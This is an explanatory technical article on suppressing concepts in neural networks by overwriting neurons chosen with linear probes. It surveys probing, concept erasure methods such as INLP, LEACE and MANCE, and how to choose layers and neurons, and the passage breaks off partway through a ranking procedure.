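# Suppressing a Concept in a Neural Network by Overwriting Neurons Found with Linear Probes

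## Neurons, concepts and linear probes

A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, arranged in layers, that learns its behaviour from examples. An image classifier takes a photograph's pixels and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, while a language model takes a text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The numbers inside a trained network often carry information about concepts such as stripes, insults or passenger wagons, even though no programmer wrote rules for them. Concept suppression tries to stop one such concept from influencing the output while the network runs, without changing the trained weights. In one version, an analyst trains a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, on the internal numbers, uses it to pick out the units most closely associated with the concept, and overwrites their values.

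One reason to overwrite neurons is to find out what a network's output depends on. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give the example of a network that sorts pictures of trains. We might want to know whether it would still label a particular train as a freight train if it had detected a passenger car in place of a freight wagon. Changing the network's internal values tests this more directly than painting a passenger car into the picture, because the network may misread the edited picture. Overwriting can also correct a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as the grass behind the cows in most photographs of them. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) describes methods for working out which concepts to strengthen or suppress so that a model predicts the correct label. Suppression can also reduce unwanted output. Lee,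 Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe an experiment on an image generator in which removing the units that represented trees produced scenes with fewer trees. In language models, the unwanted output may be hate speech, which *NEAT* (2025) uses as an example of a concept to trace to particular neurons, starting from a list of hate-related words.

### What a neuron computes

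A neuron takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant c, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

activation = φ(u·x + c)

Here u is the list of weights, and u·x is the sum of each weight times its input. Training sets u and c, which then stay fixed, so the activation changes only when the input does. A common choice of φ returns u·x + c when that is positive and zero otherwise. With weights (1, −2) and constant 0.5, the inputs (3, 1) give an activation of 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The inputs (1, 1) give 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0.

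A layer's activation vector a lists the activations of all m neurons in the layer, and it can be very long. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) examines an early block of the image classifier ResNet-50 that outputs a 28 × 28 grid with 256 channels, or 200,704 numbers for a single photograph. Each channel holds the results of one filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position of the image. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole grid, which left 256 numbers. Some authors count a whole filter as one neuron, while others count every position separately.

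In language models, the word "neuron" has two meanings, and the difference matters when overwriting one. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention blocks with MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) blocks. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, while MLP blocks apply the same computation to each position separately. An MLP block expands its input into a long vector of hidden activations h, then uses a matrix to compress h into a shorter output vector m. The model adds m to the residual stream, a running total from which later blocks take their input. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for a hidden unit, which is one entry of h. Other work uses the word for one coordinate of the layer's output, which is an entry of m or of the residual stream.

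Overwriting does different things in the two cases. The output of the block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each hidden unit:

m = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … (plus a constant in some models)

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a hidden unit as adding its activation hⱼ times a fixed vector dⱼ to the residual stream. Replacing hⱼ with a value v shifts the block's output m by (v − hⱼ)dⱼ, a step along a single direction that may change every coordinate. Replacing one coordinate of m changes only that number, though every hidden unit in the block may have contributed to it.

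Hidden units can also be expected to be better targets for intervention, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry of h separately. The residual stream's coordinates are not special in this way, because one could rotate them, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with entirely different "neurons". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a set of axes that the architecture singles out a privileged basis, and generally reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). They looked for small sets of units that would preserve the model's preference for the right verb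 while all the remaining units were held at their average activations. The sets of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. With an improved method of ranking the units, about 200 hidden units were nearly enough. Subject-verb agreement is grammatically simple, however, and a concept such as hostility may be spread across many more units.

### Defining a concept and training a probe

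A "concept" here is a property that people define, in practice with a positive set P of examples that have it and a negative set N of examples that lack it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) suggest defining "curly" with a set of pictures of hairstyles and textures. The sets can be small, and for some experiments Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine.

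This definition is convenient, but it makes the concept whatever separates P from N, whether or not the analyst had it in mind. If every striped photograph in P shows an animal on grass, the sets define a mixture of stripes, animals and grass. Kim and colleagues found a mild case when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a concept they had labelled "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, probably because the CEO pictures included suits and ties. They also warn that even a random set of images will yield a concept of a sort. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random negatives and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent. Naming a set makes the problem easy to overlook, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns of confirmation bias in people who assume that a trained probe has captured the concept they intended.

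A linear probe is a classifier that takes a layer's activation vector and returns a probability p that the concept is present:

p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds one weight per neuron, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The analyst finds w and b by logistic regression, which chooses them to minimise the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. A positive example with p = 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with p = 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes count heavily. The problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Training the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio, who named these classifiers "probes", compare them to thermometers placed at many points in the model.

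Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a probe on it has weights w = (2.0, −0.5, 0.1) and bias b = −1. If a striped photograph produces the activations a = (1.2, 0.4, 3.0), then w·a + b = 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Replacing the first activation with 0.1, a value typical of photographs without stripes, lowers the sum to −0.7 and p to about 0.33. The third neuron has the largest activation, but its weight is so small that it hardly affects the result.

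### The procedure on one example

Suppose an analyst suspects that a classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes, an example popularized by Kim and colleagues. The target concept is "has stripes". The analyst collects perhaps 200 photographs with stripes (shirts, deckchairs, tigers) and 200 without, matching the two sets as closely as possible in other respects, then runs all 400 through the network and records the activation vector of one layer for each. The analyst trains the probe on most of these vectors and tests it on the rest, because a probe with many weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly and still be useless on new ones.

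If the probe does well on the held-out photographs, its weights give a first ranking of the neurons. The analyst selects those with the largest weights, usually after correcting for the neurons' different scales, to form the set S of concept neurons. For each neuron j in S, the analyst needs a replacement value vⱼ. One choice is the concept-absent value, which is the neuron's mean or median activation on inputs that lack the concept.

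Then comes the overwriting. When a new photograph arrives, the network computes as usual up to the chosen layer, and a few lines of added code change the activation vector:

a′ⱼ = vⱼ if j is in S, and a′ⱼ = aⱼ otherwise

The remaining layers run on a′. Suppression means overwriting neurons in this way to stop the concept from influencing the output. The weights don't change, so deleting the added code restores the original network. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) also distinguishes suppression, which changes activations during the run, from weight ablation, which permanently sets weights to zero. In that paper, however, suppression means subtracting a whole direction from the activation vector instead of overwriting single neurons.

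Finally, the analyst compares the network's outputs with and without the overwriting. If the classifier relies on stripes, the probability of "zebra" should fall for photographs of zebras. Its outputs for photographs of brown horses should change little, and it should handle other concepts, such as spots, as before. Completeness is how thoroughly the intervention removes the target concept, and selectivity is how little it changes the others. An intervention can easily have one without the other. For example, setting every neuron in the layer to a constant would be complete but not selective, because it would remove every other concept as well as stripes.

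De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite carried out nearly all of this on a classifier with about two million neurons, trained to recognise one class of trains in synthetic pictures. They scored each neuron separately, by how well its own activations told the two example sets apart, instead of using the weights of a single probe for the whole layer as in the outline above. The pictures follow logical rules, which determine in advance which outputs should change when a concept is removed. For example, any train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train, and all war trains belong to the class in question. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used 200 examples in each set and wrote concept-absent medians into between 11 and 21 neurons, depending on the concept. The output changed in 91 to 100 per cent of the test pictures where it should have changed, and stayed the same in at least 98 per cent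 of those where it should have stayed the same. These results are very good, but the setting was very favourable, with clean pictures, known rules and four concepts that all mattered to the network's task. The presence of a long wagon did not matter to the task, and even the 20 best neurons predicted it with an average accuracy of only 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

### Readable, used, and separately removable

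Showing that the whole procedure has worked requires separate evidence for each of three claims. High probe accuracy or a changed output is not enough on its own.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be read from the activations. A probe's accuracy on new examples supports only this claim, which can be true even of an untrained network. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a network with random weights, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent in the later layers. Since the network had not yet learned any task, it could hardly have been using the identity of the digits.

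Even if a probe can detect a concept, the network may not use it. Lee and colleagues point out that because the analyst trains the probe separately, it may pick up a mere correlation between activations and concept. *Concept backpropagation* (2023) includes the same caveat. In the three-neuron example, overwriting the first neuron lowered p from 0.82 to 0.33 by arithmetic alone, and would have done so even if every later layer ignored that neuron. Evidence that the network uses the concept has to come from the network's own output. The experiment in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) therefore sets selected units of a language model to very low or very high values (the 1st or 99th percentile of their usual range) and records changes in the probes' classification separately from changes in the model's one-word answer.

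The strongest claim is that removing the concept changes only what depends on it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) aims for this by suppressing the part of each activation that is due to one concept and preserving what other concepts contribute. A fall in the probability of "zebra" cannot establish the claim, because general damage to the network would also lower that probability. Even in tiny models, removing one concept can affect others. In the colour experiments of *Sparse Concept Anchoring*, one small network had a dimension reserved for red, and zeroing that dimension's weights made the network worse at reproducing both red and its opposite, cyan.

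Some changes in other concepts are correct, however. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote the concept "empty train" into the network for 1,000 pictures of trains with passenger cars, and in 95.6 per cent of them a probe for passenger cars switched from present to absent. This change is correct because an empty train has no passenger cars. Writing "passenger car" into pictures of empty trains turned "empty train" off in only 2 per cent of cases, so the network had learned the relation in only one direction. An analyst therefore needs some independent idea of which concepts depend on the target before counting a change elsewhere as damage.

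Removing one concept cleanly is harder when the same neurons also serve others. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The best-known example, from an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). Overwriting such a neuron to suppress cats would also interfere with cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own, nearly perpendicular direction in activation space. Elhage and colleagues produced this in small artificial networks, one of which fitted five features into two dimensions once each feature was rare enough that they seldom interfered with one another. Researchers now dispute how far this explanation holds for large models. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation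 for the classic image-model cases, and Tigges and colleagues find that most neurons in a recent language model have a single role or one that clearly dominates, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even so, one of their neurons adds the name "John" both in text about the evangelist and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so overwriting it on every input would affect both.

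## How concept-based interpretability led to neuron suppression

Neuron suppression grew from attempts to match parts of a network to human concepts, and from later attempts to remove a concept and see what changed. Several of its weaknesses were already visible in early work that had other aims.

### Labelling single neurons

Part of the inspiration came from neuroscience. In *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception*, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2023) cite the discovery of concept cells, brain cells so selective that they seem to represent the meaning of a stimulus. They also cite optogenetics, which lets experimenters learn what chosen neurons do by switching them on or off with light. Artificial networks suit such experiments much better than brains, since anyone who has the network can read and change every activation. The analogy is only a motivation, though, and researchers still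 have to examine a trained network to find out whether it contains anything like concept cells.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked systematically at image classifiers, counting each whole filter as one neuron. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each filter k, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the collection. The places above the threshold, enlarged to the size of the image, form a mask Mₖ. An overlap score, known as intersection over union (IoU), compares this mask with the pixels L_c that carry the label of concept c:

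IoU(k, c) = Σ|Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ|Mₖ ∪ L_c|

The sums run over the images. If a filter's masks cover 100,000 pixels, the labelled dogs cover 300,000, and 80,000 pixels belong to both, the score is 80,000/320,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, although the examples on the project's website for one ResNet layer score between about 0.09 and 0.29. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for interpretable filters, compared with 91 per cent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels, because the collection had few suitable names for simple patterns.

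Earlier research had found single neurons no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons, which raised some doubt about whether they should be labelled at all. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation leaves the network's outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Concepts in this layer therefore line up with individual neurons far more often than with arbitrary directions, which is a good reason to try intervening on neurons. However, this does not show that a detector contains the whole concept. The score uses only the strongest activations, and Bau and colleagues kept only the best label for each filter, even when it detected several concepts.

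In the same year, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a language model. They had trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network reads text one byte at a time and carries forward a memory of 4,096 numbers, each of which is a neuron. To classify texts as positive or negative, they fitted a linear probe with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and they found the sentiment neuron by inspecting the weights. A threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.30 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a probe on all 4,096 neurons. Holding the neuron at +1 or −1 while the network generated text made it write positive or negative reviews, respectively.

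This is already most of the suppression procedure, with a probe, a selected neuron and an overwritten value. But the aim was to steer text towards positive or negative sentiment, so the overwritten values were extreme rather than typical of text without the concept. Overwriting the neuron also didn't fully control sentiment, since reviews generated with it set to −1 sometimes included positive sentences. The setting was also favourable, because sentiment affects much of the wording of product reviews, and a network trained only on them may be unusually likely to develop a neuron for it.

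### From single neurons to directions

A layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in the images it processes, so many concepts presumably involve combinations of filters. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) studied this using the images from *Network Dissection*. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on the filters' activations, averaged over the image. They then trained new probes on only the filters with the largest absolute weights in the first probe, and measured how accuracy grew with the number of filters. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, accuracy for most categories of concept levelled off by about 50 filters, though scenes needed only about 15. The probe on all the filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 88 per cent of concepts, and most of the exceptions had 20 or fewer positive training examples.

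Fong and Vedaldi also found filters that several concepts share. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of filters were each the best single filter for outlining at least 20 different concepts. This complicates suppression, because overwriting one filter will often leave much of a concept in place, while overwriting 50 is likely to disturb other concepts. But in the last convolutional layer, the probe's weights and the overlap scores were significantly correlated for about 82 per cent of concepts, which gives some support to using a probe's weights to choose neurons.

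Researchers had begun using linear probes two years earlier to compare layers. Alain and Bengio trained a probe at each depth to predict the network's own output classes. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 94 per cent after an early block and 31 per cent after the last one. No layer can add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, so Alain and Bengio attributed the improvement to the layers rearranging the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's accuracy therefore reflects how easily a linear classifier can read a concept, and a concept that no linear probe can detect may still be present. This distinction became important once researchers began trying to remove concepts.

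Kim and colleagues used probes to find out whether a concept matters to a particular decision. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), takes a probe's weight vector, scales it to length 1, and treats the result v as the concept's direction. If h(a) is the network's score for "zebra" when the layer's activations are a, the sensitivity of that score to stripes is the directional derivative

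S = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a)·v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how quickly the zebra score changes with each activation. The probe in the earlier example had weights (2.0, −0.5, 0.1), which scale to v = (0.97, −0.24, 0.05). If the gradient for one photograph is (0.8, 0.4, −1.0), then S is about 0.63, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, so 180 photographs out of 200 would give a score of 0.9. Kim and colleagues compare the TCAV scores from repeated training runs with 0.5, which they take to mean no relation.

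To check TCAV, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose reliance on a concept they could estimate independently. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the captions were wrong, and trained a network on each version. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate how much each one relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. People identified the more important concept from the maps only 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

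TCAV can diagnose a problem but cannot correct it. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Kim and colleagues found that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease was influencing the "mild" grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted to make the model give this sign less weight. TCAV also relies on a derivative, which describes the effect of a very small step. Removing stripes altogether is a large step, and the score could change differently over that distance.

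### Networks built around concepts

If concepts don't reliably have their own neurons, one can train a network so that they do. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give one layer exactly one neuron per concept and train each neuron to predict its concept. The network's answer is f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept predictions and f turns those predictions into an answer. In the version that trains both parts together, the quantity to minimise is

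error on the task + λ × error on the concepts

with λ setting how closely the neurons must follow the concept labels. If a radiologist notices that the network has mistaken an artefact in an x-ray for a bone spur, she can overwrite the bone-spur neuron and get a corrected diagnosis.

The bottleneck reduced accuracy modestly at most. In classifying 200 bird species, the jointly trained bottleneck network was wrong on 19.9 per cent of photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. In grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the bottleneck network was slightly more accurate. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes on the ordinary bird network, and these mispredicted 9.3 per cent of concept labels, about three times the bottleneck's 3.1 per cent. So even with plentiful labels, a linear probe can't necessarily read every concept accurately from an ordinarily trained network.

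Their explanation of why the bottleneck works, that all the information passes through the concept neurons, also applies to neuron suppression. If some information could reach the answer by another route, overwriting a concept neuron would not change that concept alone, because the rest of the network could still draw on the input. An ordinary network may have many such routes. Concept bottleneck models avoid them but need concept labels for the training data.

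Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, make a smaller change. They replace a normalisation step in an existing network with a new module, then train for one more pass through the data. The concept examples can come from a separate collection. The module first "whitens" the activations, which means that it centres them, gives them equal variance and removes the correlations between them:

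ψ(a) = W(a − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here μ is the mean activation vector and Σ the covariance matrix. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so Chen and colleagues can choose a rotation that lines up concepts with neurons. They look for perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … that maximize the sum, over all concepts j, of the average of qⱼ·ψ(a) over the examples of concept j.

The altered networks were about as accurate as the originals, but an axis reserved for a concept can only capture what its layer can represent. In early layers, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, so overwriting it there would suppress that colour pattern more than the concept of an aeroplane. Chen and colleagues defend the redesign by arguing that looking for concepts in an ordinary network after training is risky, because information about a concept may be scattered over many neurons,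 and the directions of unrelated concepts can look alike if the activations are not centred. These objections apply to neuron suppression as much as to TCAV. But retraining is not always possible, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite rule it out because they want to study networks already in use.

### Removing a concept to test whether the network uses it

For an existing network, another option is to delete the concept from its activations and see whether the output changes. INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe with weights w and subtracts the part of each activation vector that lies along w:

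a′ = a − [(w·a)/(w·w)] w

With the same example probe and the activations (1.2, 0.4, 3.0), w·a is 2.5 and w·w is 4.26, so a′ is about (0.03, 0.69, 2.94). Now w·a′ = 0, and the probe returns the same probability for every input. A newly trained probe may still detect the concept along another direction, so INLP repeats the process until linear probes do no better than guessing. In amnesic probing, from 2021, Elazar and colleagues use such edits to remove a property from a model's activations, run the rest of the model on the edited activations, and compare its predictions with the original ones.

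INLP takes many rounds, and each round removes another direction along with any other information that lies on it. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) presents a method that needs only a single calculation, and proves that no linear classifier can detect the concept afterwards and that the edit distorts the activations as little as possible. The edit makes the average activation vector the same for inputs with and without the concept. No weighted sum of activations then differs on average between the two groups, so a method such as logistic regression cannot learn to tell them apart. Belrose and colleagues applied the edit at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, to measure how much the model relies on parts of speech.

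The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 0 on inputs without the concept, and is −1 half the time and +1 half the time on inputs with it. The average activation is 0 in both groups, so logistic regression gives the neuron a weight of zero, but a classifier that squares the activation separates the groups perfectly. The later layers of a network are nonlinear and could use such a pattern.

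Nor does least distortion mean that other concepts survive. In a set of biographies, for example, gender and profession may be correlated, and removing one can damage the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, present a method called SPLINCE, which protects a label that the analyst names in advance. It multiplies the activations by a matrix P that satisfies two conditions:

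P·Cov(a, concept) = 0 and P·Cov(a, label) = Cov(a, label)

SPLINCE removes the concept's linear relation to the activations while leaving the label's linear relation to them unchanged. For a yes-or-no concept and label, this is possible unless the concept's covariance vector with the activations points along the same line as the label's. In tests that included biographies, SPLINCE reduced performance on the main task less than earlier methods did, but it protects only what the analyst specifies.

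*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) addresses both problems, nonlinear traces and damage to concepts that nobody listed. To measure how much linear methods leave behind, the researchers first edited activations from 13 language models to remove gender, sycophancy or safety, then trained a small nonlinear network to recover the concept. The network still beat the best constant guess by about 19 percentage points on average after LEACE, and by about 15 after INLP.

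MANCE is based on the hypothesis that activations from real inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that edits that move activations off this surface do unnecessary damage. The method trains a nonlinear probe and computes the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. It then finds the nearest unedited activation vectors, works out the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the edit that lies along those directions. It limits each step to a fraction of the distance to these neighbours, then repeats the process with newly trained probes.

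When Avitan and colleagues applied MANCE after LEACE, the excess accuracy fell from 19.1 to 1.5 points, and a related concept that was meant to survive lost at most one point. The restriction to the surface seems to matter, because an otherwise similar procedure without it left 6 to 10 points of excess accuracy and exceeded the permitted damage in many cases. All these figures come from probes, not from the models' own outputs.

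### Suppressing chosen neurons

Erasure methods generally change the whole activation vector. In the INLP example, all three activations changed, even though the probe gave most of its weight to the first. Neuron suppression edits only selected neurons, so it combines the older work on labelling neurons with the idea of using removal as a test. It offers no guarantee like LEACE's, because the unedited neurons may still carry the concept, but the edit is easy to inspect and leaves every other activation in the layer unchanged.

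Early versions of neuron suppression appeared alongside the erasure methods. In 2018 Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons in language networks with linear probes and set them to zero to measure how much performance dropped. Lee and colleagues describe later experiments that find neurons by other means. For example, Dai and colleagues looked for neurons in the language model BERT that contribute to recalling a particular fact, such as that Rome is the capital of Italy, then suppressed or doubled those neurons' activations and measured the change in accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with the value it would have had if the sentence's subject were plural instead of singular, and recorded the effect on the choice of verb.

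Finlayson and colleagues' replacement value has a definite meaning, whereas zero may be an unusual activation for a neuron and need not mean that anything is absent. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite similarly argue that interventions that write in zeros, noise or activations from another input don't necessarily express a concept that people have defined. Their own method, which they first tested in 2023 and extended to traffic signs in 2025, can add a concept as well as remove it. They contrast this with an earlier method that could only remove a property. They also try to find all the neurons that are sensitive to a concept, since a few may be enough to detect it but not to control it.

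Meanwhile, much of the field had moved away from single neurons. Shared filters and polysemantic neurons suggested that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis, and superposition offered an explanation, since a layer has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, as *Probing the Probes* points out. Sparse autoencoders try to recover the directions that the network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

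a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant, with most of the f's equal to zero

The autoencoder needs no labelled examples, and its list of directions can be many times longer than the number of neurons. An analyst can suppress one direction by setting its f to zero. But someone has to train the autoencoder and work out what its directions mean, and the rebuilt activations never quite match the originals. In late 2026, Shone, Dunlap and others argued for returning to neurons.

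## Selecting neurons with a linear probe

Suppressing a concept requires choosing which neurons to overwrite, and a single layer may contain thousands of candidates. The usual approach is to score every neuron using labelled examples and keep those above some cut-off. Several scoring methods are in common use, and they can give quite different neurons the highest scores.

### Preparing the examples

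The positive and negative sets should normally be the same size. If nine examples in ten lack the concept, a probe that always answers "absent" is right 90 per cent of the time. With equal sets it is right only half the time, so higher accuracy on new examples means the probe has learned some difference between the sets. *Probing the Probes* trains each probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. For *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 texts of each kind for each of four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness) and trained probes on two small language models.

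Two sets of equal size can still contain misleading cues, so it helps to match their content as well. For toxicity, Palit and colleagues paired each toxic sentence with a clean rewrite that had the same meaning, so that the probe could not tell them apart by topic. Reasoning was harder to match, and they compared questions that take several steps with trivia questions from a different collection. A component that responds to comparisons such as "fiction from nonfiction" turned up in their analysis of 71 reasoning questions and no trivia questions. A probe trained on these sets may be detecting comparisons as much as reasoning.

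An experiment in *Probing the Probes* suggests how much of a probe's accuracy can come from such cues. The researchers trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 kinds of object, then collected images that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing the object. They used these images as the positive examples for a second probe, so none of its training images contained the object. The second probes still detected the objects with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary ones. The two kinds of probe agree partly because the first probe's mistakes were used to train the second. But the probe for cars seemed to respond to roads and vegetation, and an analyst who selected neurons by its weights would probably overwrite some road neurons too.

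The analyst must also choose which activations to record. In a language model, every word fragment has its own activation vector, and Palit and colleagues used the one at the last fragment of the text. In an image classifier, a probe can either weight every position of a filter separately or pool each filter over the whole image. Separate weights require more data and make the probe more likely to rely on accidental cues. In *Probing the Probes*, several position-by-position probes for buildings relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps as a sign of open sky, and pooling made this much less common. Pooling also yields a list of whole filters, which is useful if the analyst plans to overwrite whole filters.

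### Choosing a layer

A common way to choose a layer is to train a probe at each one and pick the layer whose probe is most accurate. Palit and colleagues object that the concept may form at a different layer. Information that an early block writes into the residual stream can remain readable many layers later, even if no block in between processes it. A probe may therefore be accurate at a layer only because the residual stream has retained the concept from an earlier one.

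They look instead for the layer where the concept grows fastest. At each layer ℓ they compute a concept direction v_ℓ of length 1, and average the score v_ℓ·x_ℓ over the examples that have the concept, where x_ℓ is the residual stream. If s_ℓ is this average, they choose the layer with the largest rise,

s_ℓ − s_(ℓ−1),

provided that the probe's accuracy there is within a few percentage points of its peak. In Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, probes could detect toxicity from the early layers onwards, but the score rose most steeply at layer 22, near the end. For truthfulness the steepest rise came at layer 14.

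The objection to using accuracy alone is sound, but the replacement score also has problems. It depends on the size of the activations as well as their direction, so it can rise just because activations in the residual stream have grown. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the rule picked layer 1 for truthfulness, although the probe's accuracy there was only 55.2 per cent. Palit and colleagues also found that two components in the first layer of Gemma, which respond to insults and swear words, accounted for much of the variation in the toxicity score, so layer 22 may be amplifying the concept more than introducing it.

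Suppression may fail if the analyst overwrites neurons before the concept has fully formed, because later blocks may rebuild it from other information, or long afterwards, because intermediate blocks may already have used it. The best layer also depends on what counts as a neuron. In the personality trait experiment in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, probes on the residual stream of Llama 3 8B were already accurate about a fifth of the way through the model. But the 1,000 MLP hidden units most closely associated with each trait were concentrated around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, so probe accuracy on the residual stream would have been a poor guide to where they were.

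De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite score each neuron separately, so they can select neurons from any layer instead of choosing one layer first. Most of the neurons they selected came from the dense layers, in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and the neurons for more abstract concepts tended to come from the later ones. A single probe trained on a few hundred examples could hardly cover two million neurons in this way.

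### What the penalty does to the weights

Even within one layer, there are often more neurons than examples, so a probe can fit its training examples perfectly. This happened for all 148 concepts in *Probing the Probes*. When the fit is perfect, logistic regression has no finite best solution, because doubling all the weights moves the predicted probabilities closer to the correct labels and lowers the loss further. The weights grow until the software stops, and different training algorithms can end up with noticeably different directions, so a ranking based on these weights partly reflects the choice of algorithm.

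Adding a penalty for large weights solves this. In its general form, the quantity to minimise becomes

average log loss + λ₁ Σ|wⱼ| + λ₂ Σwⱼ²

where the sums run over the neurons, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. With λ₂ = 0 this is an L1 penalty, also called lasso, and with λ₁ = 0 it is an L2 penalty, or ridge. Using both gives the elastic net. Each penalty amounts to an assumption about how the network stores concepts. L1 suits a concept that depends on a few neurons and gives most of the others a weight of exactly zero, while L2 suits a concept to which many neurons contribute a little.

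The penalties differ most in how they treat correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations, and the probe needs a combined weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2λ₁ whether the weights are (2, 0) or (1, 1), so it doesn't favour either split, and if one neuron is slightly less noisy it may receive all the weight. The L2 penalty is 4λ₂ for (2, 0) but only 2λ₂ for (1, 1), so it favours an even split. The elastic net also splits the weight between the two neurons, but it can still set the weights of uninformative neurons to zero.

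L1 alone is risky for suppression because it may select only one of two identical neurons. If the analyst overwrites only that neuron, the other still carries the concept. L2 divides the weight among identical neurons, so they can rank low even when they are informative. If ten identical neurons share a combined weight of 2, each receives 0.2, and all ten rank below a less informative neuron with no copies and a weight of 0.5. The elastic net reduces the first problem but not the second.

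### Ranking neurons by their weights

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used the elastic net to rank neurons in recurrent networks for translation and language modelling. A neuron in this work is one coordinate of the network's state vector, and the translation model had about 2,000. Dalvi and colleagues recorded the activations for every word in 20,000 sentences and trained a linear probe to predict properties such as part of speech. They then ranked the neurons in four steps:

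1. For each label, such as "noun" or "verb", sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights, since a large negative weight is as informative as a large positive one.
2. Choose a small percentage p. For each label, take neurons from the top until their absolute weights add up to p per cent of that label's total.
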